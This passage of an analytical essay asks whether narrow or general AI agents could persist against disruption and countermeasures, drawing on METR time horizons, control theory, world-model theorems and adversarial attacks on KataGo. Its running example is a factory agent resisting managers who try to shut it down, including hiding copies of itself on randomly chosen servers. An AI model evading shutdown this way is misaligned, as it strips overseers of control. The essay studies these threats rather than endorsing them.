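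Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five leading models in the earlier of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard, as one would expect if errors compounded. In the later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used AI tools for much of the mathematics and then checked it. Its conclusions also depend on the assumption that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, which Zhao could not test with this data because no task appears at two lengths. Long tasks may instead be harder per minute. The owners can therefore use time horizons to estimate how often an agent completes jobs of a given length, but time horizons are poor evidence about whether it recovers from its mistakes.

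### A million steps without an error

An unreliable system can complete a very long task if something catches each error before the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, language models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate quickly fell to zero.

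Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call supplied the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For every step, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came with confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

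If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the correct answer wins a vote that requires a lead of $k$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of roughly one in a thousand for short responses. At that rate, a system without voting has essentially no chance of completing a million steps. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

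Voting relies on correct answers agreeing, and few decisions in a factory allow that. In the puzzle, two correct answers for the same move are identical. But if a system asks a model three times what to do about a flooded road, the model may suggest using a barge, taking a longer route, and doing a week of maintenance. All three are sensible, but none gets a second vote. The system can also reject a move in the puzzle and simply call the model again, whereas a factory can't take back an order it has already placed.

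The method also requires $p$ to be above one half and errors in different samples to be mostly unrelated. In a test on 10,000 steps, two separate runs never went wrong on the same step, but in the full task one step took 18 rounds of voting. If a pressure gauge sticks, every sample starts from the same false reading, so they all vote for the same wrong answer.

Nothing broke during the experiment and nobody interfered, so all the errors were the system's own. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test execution separately from insight. Their result is good evidence that a long project doesn't always need a resourceful agent, at least when someone has already found the plan and divided it into steps that a simple check can cover. They acknowledge that it's an open question whether important real problems can be divided this way.

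### Enough responses

Detecting a problem helps only if the system has a suitable response to it. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how many different responses a regulator needs and called the result the law of requisite variety. Suppose eight disturbances heat a factory's cooling water by between 1 and 8 degrees, and the controller can either do nothing or cool the water by 4 degrees. It cools the water whenever the disturbance exceeds 4 degrees.

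| Disturbance | Result if it does nothing | Result if it cools by 4° | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1° | +1° | −3° | +1° |
| +2° | +2° | −2° | +2° |
| +3° | +3° | −1° | +3° |
| +4° | +4° | 0° | +4° |
| +5° | +5° | +1° | +1° |
| +6° | +6° | +2° | +2° |
| +7° | +7° | +3° | +3° |
| +8° | +8° | +4° | +4° |

The rule leaves four possible temperatures, and no other rule can leave fewer. Each response produces a given temperature for only one disturbance, so with two responses, a temperature can result from at most two disturbances. Eight disturbances therefore produce at least four temperatures. In general, if no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses leave at least $D/R$ outcomes. doc.surf's *variety cybernetics* has a similar table in which six disturbances and three responses leave two outcomes. The controller in the factory would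 need eight responses to hold the water at a single temperature.

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected this law with a theorem of Claude Shannon's about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. Measured in bits, as in Shannon's theory, the eight disturbances have a variety of 3, the two responses a variety of 1, and the four outcomes a variety of 2. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version of the law that allows for buffering:

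$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

Here $V(E)$ is the variety of outcomes, $V(D)$ and $V(R)$ are the varieties of disturbances and responses, and $K$ is the variety that passive buffers absorb. A water tank large enough to give neighbouring disturbances, such as +1° and +2°, the same effect would remove one bit and leave two outcomes instead of four. A year's stock in the warehouse similarly absorbs late deliveries. A factory can thus persist by having either more responses or larger buffers.

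A regulator needs enough responses, but it must also know which one to use, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*. In the simplest case, this knowledge is a list that pairs each disturbance with an action, like the one built into a thermostat. A narrow controller can therefore meet both requirements if its makers can list the disturbances in advance. If they can't, a system that can combine actions has a large advantage. Ten basic actions, such as telephoning, paying and shutting a valve, make 1,000 different sequences of three, but the system needs problem-solving competence to find the right one.

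A thermostat detects a disturbance only through the temperature change it is supposed to prevent, so it can never prevent all of that change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a passage that applies this limit to every "error-controlled" regulator. The delay may only let the temperature drift by a degree or two when the problem is with cooling water, but an agent that waits for the error caused by a power cut will already be shut down, so it needs some other source of information about what the managers intend.

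### Regulators and models

A regulator that anticipates disturbances seems to need some model of what it regulates. In their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", Roger Conant and Ashby considered regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible (by minimising their entropy, a measure of uncertainty) without being more complicated than necessary. They proved that such a regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, and interpreted this correspondence as a model.

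This is a very weak sense of "model". If the best way to cool a factory is always to run the pump at full speed, a switch taped to "on" satisfies the theorem. Richens and Everitt (2024) also object, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that the correspondence can be trivial. According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Conant and Ashby did not show that every good regulator is a model, because their theorem excludes unnecessarily complex ones. The same paper proves a replacement theorem in which every good regulator has a model, but that model can also be trivial, and it depends on how an observer describes the system, not on the system alone. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) also describes the original theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

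Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares with Conant and Ashby's theorem. To cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates them. If the river that supplies a factory's cooling water warms and cools once a day, the controller needs something inside it that follows a daily cycle, but not a model of the river itself. The model only has to be as broad as the class of disturbances, so a narrow system can contain a sufficient model for a narrow class of failures.

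### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and Everitt obtained a stronger result than Conant and Ashby's by asking what an observer could work out from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent must predict whether a pump will work or fail, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An experimenter announces that she will break the pump with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. If the pump's natural chance of failing is $x$, its overall chance of failing is $q+(1-q)x$, and an optimal agent switches its prediction from "works" to "fails" when this reaches one half. If it switches at $q=0.375$, then $x$ must be 0.2. The agent never has to state this probability, but its choices could not be optimal at every $q$ unless they reflected it.

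Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks of causes. They model the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. They test the agent under local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention is an outside change to a single variable, such as breaking the pump. They prove that, for almost all such environments, if an agent is optimal under every mixture, its choices determine the complete network of causes that affect its score.

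A less than optimal agent reveals an approximate network. Suppose the agent's regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible, is never more than $\delta$. The errors in the network's probabilities are then zero at $\delta=0$ and grow in proportion to $\delta$ while it is small, though some weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with a slightly inaccurate causal model can use it to find choices with correspondingly small regret.

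The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under changes to every variable in the environment, although someone tells it what has changed. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment but must not affect it, so the theorem covers predicting a pump's failure but not repairing the pump. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this last restriction. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation".

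Richens and Everitt also exclude changes to the agent's decision itself, and this exclusion matters more for shutdown. Managers make such a change when they override the agent's orders or cut its power. An agent could therefore meet every condition of the theorem, and have a good causal model of each pump and supplier, without representing its own off switch.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose actions affect its environment. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. The agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report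 the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

From the agent's choices alone, an algorithm can then estimate every transition probability in the environment. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The algorithm gives the agent goals that each consist of two incompatible alternatives and records which one the agent pursues. A competent agent tends to choose the more likely one, so its choices contain information about the probabilities, as the pump predictions did.

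Suppose a valve sticks with probability 0.2 and $\delta=0.1$. With goals of 10 subgoals, the estimate of that probability can be off by as much as 0.2, so it may be useless. With 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.06. An agent with $\delta=0.9$ fails much more often, but it must have an equally accurate model if it maintains that level of success on goals of about 900 subgoals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next state can be optimal without any model of the transition probabilities. In Christiano's objection to Soares, the agent that learned only to earn good hourly ratings resembles this case if each rating depends only on the next state.

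The theorem helps least with rare events. If a pump seizes with probability 0.001 in a given step, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ and 101 subgoals may estimate that probability with an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the true value. It could treat the seizure as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. To guarantee an error no larger than the probability itself, the goals would need more than 2,200 subgoals. Many disruptions are rare transitions like this, so an agent can have an accurate model of the factory's ordinary operation without knowing what might stop it.

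The word "general" in the paper's title also has a special meaning. The agent must be able to pursue many goals, but those goals can all be within one small environment. Richens and colleagues tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. A chess program would be general in this sense if it could steer the game to any position or sequence of positions someone named, as reliably as the rules and its opponent allowed, even if it knew nothing outside chess. The theorem therefore supports a link between flexible competence and a world model, but it gives no reason to think that narrow systems lack a model of their own domain.

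Pursuing new goals in a familiar environment requires less knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. If a machine's temperature and vibration always rise together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. But if somebody fits a damper that reduces the vibration, the agent needs to know whether vibration causes the heat in order to predict whether the temperature will fall too. Disruptions often change how the environment works, so Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem, which covers such changes, is more relevant to persistence, although its assumptions are harder to meet.

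The 2025 theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false if an agent can be switched off and nothing it does can turn it back on. The theorem further assumes that the agent observes everything, but the managers' intentions are hidden from it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses hidden information. But even if the agent's model includes the off switch, Richens and colleagues prove only that this information is present in the agent's choices, and don't claim that the agent plans with it.

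### Chance and opposition

Suppose a factory agent can handle 99 of 100 equally likely types of disruption. It will survive a random disruption 99% of the time, but an opponent who knows which type it can't handle will defeat it every time.

If disruptions of type $i$ make up a share $q_i$ of all disruptions, and the agent survives them with probability $s_i$, its average chance of surviving a disruption is $\sum_i q_i s_i$. Against an opponent who knows its weaknesses and can cause any type of disruption, its chance is the smallest $s_i$. The average can be high even when this minimum is low, if the type with the smallest $s_i$ rarely occurs by accident.

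An opponent who doesn't know the one type of disruption the agent can't handle can search for it. While the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 random disruptions, an opponent who tries each of the 100 types once is certain to defeat it, after about 50 attempts on average. The search can also be automated, as when researchers trained programs to find weaknesses in superhuman Go programs. But an opponent may get only one attempt, and each failed attempt may warn the agent.

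Greater competence can therefore help even if it doesn't remove every gap. For example, an agent that cannot handle 100 of 10,000 types of disruption has an average survival chance of 99%. If it learns to handle 90 of those 100, its average chance rises to 99.9%, and an opponent searching at random needs about 900 attempts to find a gap instead of about 100. An opponent who already knows one of the ten remaining gaps still needs only one attempt.

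The agents that Richens and colleagues trained had gaps of this kind. At every goal length they tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, even where its average shortfall was only 4%. The algorithm could still recover an accurate world model from these agents, so an agent can have a good model and still have weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. The theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, which is unrealistic when people are trying to stop the agent. Managers who see how the agent responded to the last power cut may change their tactics before the next, so an accurate record of their past behaviour can mislead the agent.

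An agent can regain some of the protection of chance by being unpredictable. If it always leaves a copy of itself on the same server, managers who know this can find it with one search. If it chooses at random among ten servers, searching one server has a 10% chance of finding the copy. But managers who can disconnect all ten servers at once by shutting off the network don't need to know which one it chose.

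## Experiments on narrow systems under changed conditions and clever opponents

Managers looking for a weakness in a factory agent could practice against a copy of it. Researchers have done this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo only plays Go, and it plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and either can capture a group of the other's stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

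Narrow systems clearly lack problem-solving competence outside their own domains, but it is more interesting to ask whether they also lack it within them. Almost every game of Go reaches positions that nobody has seen before, so a strong Go program such as KataGo has to find moves that nobody supplied. Experiments can test whether it still finds them when someone looks specifically for ways to beat it.

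### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search follows promising lines of play. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that the version they attacked was much stronger than the best human players when it used 4,096 visits.

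The researchers trained attackers by having them play against a frozen copy of KataGo. An attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights and could only make legal moves. Each attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player can lose the points for territory that still contains a few enemy stones. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but the true figure was 1.2%. When Wang and colleagues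 barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and got a different attacker. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but its network typically estimates a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Against the repaired KataGo, the attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. The unrepaired KataGo lost 36 of 50 games even with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

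The attacker loses to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo. Its method is also easy for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can replicate the strategy.

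Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. An opponent that searched for it found it using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. KataGo therefore resembles the agent that survives nearly every random disruption but can't handle one type. The attacker made only legal moves, so a narrow system can lack an answer to a countermeasure even when its variables can describe it.

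### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, even though KataGo was using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

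Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In the first, KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The second replaced the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and a ring can stretch across most of the board, so the architecture was a plausible cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it uses 32,768 visits.

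The table gives the results of new attackers against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, in which the research institute FAR.AI describes the work. The other figures come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
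| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

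The defences did make attacks harder. With enough search, each KataGo in the arms race usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The separately trained attacker almost never won when KataGo used 4,096 visits instead of 512. But that attacker had needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to reach an 81% win rate. In the "gift" attack, which did not involve rings, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevented it from capturing back.

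A later result is more encouraging but comes from an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They started games from 24 positions that already contained a ring and let the original attacker play on. The attacker won 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, which is the step that broke the other defences. Tseng's vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits, but 78% to a retrained one, even with 128 times as many visits.

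The best evidence here for the claim about narrow systems is how little KataGo learned from each defeat. It learned to handle the rings in its training games but still lost to slightly different ones. To a human, the differences are subtle, and a novice who has heard how the attack works can easily defend against all the rings. KataGo could not apply what it learned from one case to the next, which a system needs to do when nobody has supplied a response.

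It's less clear that narrowness caused the failure. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and large language models also fail badly on inputs chosen to mislead them, and language models are not narrow. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same strengths and habits, so it may never explore the positions that both misjudge. Practising against more varied opponents might help without making the program any less narrow.

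The attackers also had the advantage that KataGo's network didn't change between games. They could make it repeat the same mistake. A person who had lost 14 games out of 15 to the same trick would have tried something else by then. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during use, but they didn't test any. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence about a factory scheduler that learns from each attempt to stop it, or about one whose managers can't practise on a copy.

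### Easier games, lower scores

A system can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Farebrother, Machado and Bowling in which DQN, a program that learned Atari video games by trial and error, could not transfer its skill to more complex versions of those games. That finding is hard to interpret because people also do worse when a game gets harder, so Blüml and colleagues changed the games in ways that should make them easier, or at least no harder.

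In Pong, for example, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good clue to the ball's position, and earlier research had found that trained agents relied on this clue. In the altered version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The ball is as visible as before, but agents that depend on the paddle miss the ball. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the altered version stops the cars.

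The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, or more than 900 hours of play at normal speed. Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people, who practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes. Each person then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Average human scores rose on 13 of 15 games, sharply on 11. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned directly from the screen, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, counting only points above what random play would earn. The other agents that learned from the screen lost more.

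These 15 alterations are not a fair sample, because Blüml and colleagues picked ones that made most agents do worse and that they expected not to affect people that way. On a broader set of about 30 alterations to 17 games, every type of agent still did worse, but IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert humans. SCoBots, a type of agent that first converts the picture into a list of objects and their positions, did only about 20% worse. Colour changes hardly affected such object-based agents, but many gameplay changes did. All these agents are equally narrow, so the differences between them must come from their design and training.

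The human comparison is also imperfect because people always played the altered version last. Practice may explain some of their improvement, although tiredness would have had the opposite effect. They also already knew about balls and traffic, so in Freeway they relied partly on general reasoning and partly on prior knowledge, such as that a stationary car is easy to walk around.

Agents can learn the right response by trial and error if they are trained again. In *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the set of altered games, agents that trained on altered versions learned to master them, including Pong with the motionless opponent. The later study therefore shows a failure to adapt without retraining. A factory scheduler with the same limitation might learn to run the plant with one pump missing if it could first fail thousands of times in a simulator, but without that training it would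 be no use when the pump broke.

### Novelty without warning

DARPA, the United States' defence research agency, devoted its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to surprises of this kind. The programme defines a novelty as a situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the world (*NovPhy*, 2023). According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), some teams invented novelties and others built agents to detect, characterise and accommodate them. The novelties could concern objects, other agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals or events. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) adds that each of these levels had easy, medium and hard grades.

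One of the tests used the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports the results of one team's program, which an independent evaluator tested against entries from other teams. In each trial, the program played 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluator introduced a novelty during one of these games and kept it in place for the rest of the trial.

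Without any novelty, the program won 76% of its games. The evaluator then tested it on three categories of novelty at three levels of difficulty. In three of these nine conditions the program won more often than before, and in five its win rate fell by 1 to 15 percentage points. In the worst condition it won only 29% of its games, not far above the 25% expected for each of four equally good players. The best competing entry still won 43% in that condition, so a program built for Monopoly could do better.

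Detecting a novelty and coping with it were rather different skills. In the worst condition, the program's detection score was 48%, twice that of the best competitor, yet it won less often. In another hard condition, it scored only 32% on detection but won 82% of its games, so some novelties evidently do little harm to a player who keeps playing as before.

Win rates also depend on the other players. If a new rule hurts three simple opponents more than it hurts the program under test, the program may appear to have adapted when its play has only worsened less. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that narrow systems cannot handle anything their makers left out. The Monopoly program made plans and monitored the results of carrying them out, while the Atari agents relied only on behavior learned in training. One team's results in one game make it reasonable to guess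 that this design contributed to the difference, but they can't establish how much.

### Predicting an opponent

Game programs have long been better than people at anticipating what other people will do within their own games, though this may sound like a general ability. ELF OpenGo, a predecessor of KataGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, according to Wang and colleagues. Before each move, such a program works through many possible replies to the moves it is considering, and the replies to those.

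Poker programs also have to cope with hidden cards and bluffing. Wang and colleagues note that programs using counterfactual regret minimization have beaten professional players. Such a program plays against itself many times, calculates how much better it would have done with each action it didn't take, and then chooses the more successful actions more often. In two-player poker, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium, where even an opponent who knew the full strategy couldn't gain an advantage in the long run. Because the program has prepared for the best reply anyone could make, it is protected against an opponent who searches for weaknesses, and it doesn't need to work out what that opponent is thinking. KataGo's training did not provide this protection.

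The programs that beat KataGo are evidence that a narrow system can anticipate its opponent. KataGo chooses its moves as though it were playing a copy of itself, whereas an attacker predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the attacker that induced early passes won 15% of games if it assumed that KataGo wasn't searching, and 88% if it also simulated KataGo's search. This attacker loses to amateurs, but it could defeat a superhuman program because it had the better model of its opponent.

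In all these games, the players communicate only through their moves. Diplomacy is a harder test because its seven players, who compete for control of a map of Europe, spend much of the game negotiating alliances they are free to break. Meta's program Cicero, introduced in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), combined a language model with a planner. It inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from the game state and their conversations, made a plan, and wrote messages to get them to cooperate. It sent 5,277 messages over 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double the human players' average, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

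Cicero learned from 125,261 games that people had played online, including their negotiations, and from play against copies of itself, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Meta's algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*. Its language model was a broader component than anything inside a chess engine, but its competence was still confined to one game. In that game, it faced people who could see it as a threat, agree privately to stop it, and lie about their plans. Its success suggests that a system can anticipate human countermeasures without general intelligence.

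However, Cicero's results are averages, as KataGo's were before Wang and colleagues attacked it. Meta entered Cicero in the league anonymously, so the other players had little reason to look for weaknesses specific to a machine. Forty games are also too few to show what a determined opponent with a copy of the program could find.

### A fixed set of moves

Every system in these experiments chose from a set of moves that somebody else had fixed. KataGo can place a stone or pass, an Atari agent can move a joystick and press a button, and Cicero can give orders to its armies and fleets and send messages about them. If the league's organisers had closed Cicero's account, its skill at reading people would have been useless, because none of its moves could have kept the account open.

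These experiments therefore measure competence only with a given set of moves, and they give no reason to think that a narrow system would fail if it had more. Testing that would require adding moves to a narrow system without changing the rest of its design and training, which none of these experiments did. A factory scheduler that could also order parts and write to hauliers would at least have options when the flood closed the road. Cicero's success suggests that specialised training can teach a program to use messages well with people who have their own aims.

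Giving a system more possible actions can also give it more ways to fail. Wang and colleagues stopped the first attack on KataGo, which made the program lose by passing early, by preventing it from making that move. A scheduler that can send payments might pay a forged invoice, a mistake it could not make without access to the accounts. Driverless cars and computer worms operate where no game rules limit what others can do to them, so their record in use is more direct evidence of whether a narrow system can persist outside a game.

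## Tests of general-purpose agents in software

An agent with a command line has far more freedom than KataGo or Cicero. It can write programs, install tools and search the web, and it can combine these actions in ways nobody specified in advance. Software is therefore a good place to look for the competence that the argument attributes to general-purpose systems.

A test provides evidence of general problem-solving competence only if the agent faces something nobody prepared it for. To provide evidence of how the agent handles countermeasures, the test also needs an opponent. Most of the tests behind the best-known results don't include one.

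### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* bases METR's first time horizons on 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests share trades on past data, takes about eight hours.

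Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the typical time of those who succeeded as the length of each task. It then gave each task to each model about eight times, with software that carried out the model's commands and returned the results. Finally, it fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which $p$ is one half), and $\beta$ determines how fast $p$ falls as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the 2025 study, $\beta$ is about 0.86. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of five-hour tasks and 35% of 20-hour tasks.

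These lengths are how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page updated as new models are tested, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. By this standard, much of a year in the factory consists of short tasks, because ordering stock on Monday doesn't make ordering it on Tuesday any harder.

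A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps with the mixed group, but repeated attempts didn't get GPT-5 through the tasks it always failed. Switching to a different model may not help much either, because models tend to fail at the same tasks. In the 2025 study, the average correlation between two models' success rates was about 0.7, and still 0.38 after METR adjusted for task length.

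### Few accidents and almost no opponents

METR's tasks do contain obstacles that the agent isn't warned about, such as bugs. But a bug is usually there from the start and doesn't change before the agent finds it. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and few tasks penalize a single mistake heavily. No task involves interacting with another autonomous agent. Five tasks require code that can withstand an adversary, so an agent that does well on them has anticipated a kind of opponent, but that opponent is trying to break the code, not switch off the agent that wrote it.

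METR's procedure removes some further surprises. Its test equipment often breaks during an evaluation, and METR then restarts the runs, so the results exclude the closest equivalent to a real equipment failure such as a seized pump. This is reasonable because METR wants to compare models on the same tasks. Reviewers also look for runs in which a model earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and they can change the score. Finding an unintended way around an obstacle takes problem-solving, perhaps of the kind that might worry a manager most, but it doesn't necessarily increase a model's measured time horizon.

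To find out how much this tidiness mattered, METR listed 16 "messiness" factors, including scarce resources, irreversible mistakes, surroundings that change by themselves, and opponents who exploit weak play. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors each of the longer tasks had. These tasks averaged 3.2 factors, and none had more than eight. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would involve nine to 15. Keeping a factory open for a year would also involve most of the 16 factors.

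Models did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each additional messiness factor lowered average success by about 8%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. No task had more than eight factors, so extending the trend beyond that is unsafe. METR also chose the factors partly because models seemed to struggle with them, which may exaggerate the effect. But success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and tidier tasks.

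Whether messiness makes a task harder also depends on who is doing it. In one task, people and models had to find a fact in a collection of documents, and the instructions mentioned "the AR report". METR made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the report's name from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. This is only one task, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the disruptions that would stop a person will also stop an AI.

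### Recovering from mistakes

Failed runs provide more direct evidence about recovery than success rates do. METR read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by what went wrong.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
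| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall from 12 to 2 in the first row suggests that o1 was much better at changing its approach, although the two sets of failures aren't fully comparable because o1 failed on harder tasks. The examples also suggest that later models were better at this. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash in a program and never fixed the resulting errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released later, added code in the wrong place and made several bad repairs, then rewrote the file from scratch.

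The agents were weaker at anticipating problems. When working with an unfamiliar interface, they typically guessed how it worked and read the instructions only after an error, even though the task had told them where to find them. When they had to open a file in an unknown format, they tried one format after another, and METR never saw an agent run the simple command that would have identified the format. They also had difficulty when feedback was scarce or hard to get, as when they had to work out a hidden function from a limited number of queries.

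Guessing first works well when an error message arrives at once and the agent can try again. It would work for much of the factory's software, but not for the power cut. These agents are now old, so their particular mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. But a test that reports errors quickly and without penalty rewards recovering from mistakes much more than anticipating them, whichever model is tested.

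### From two hours to a working week

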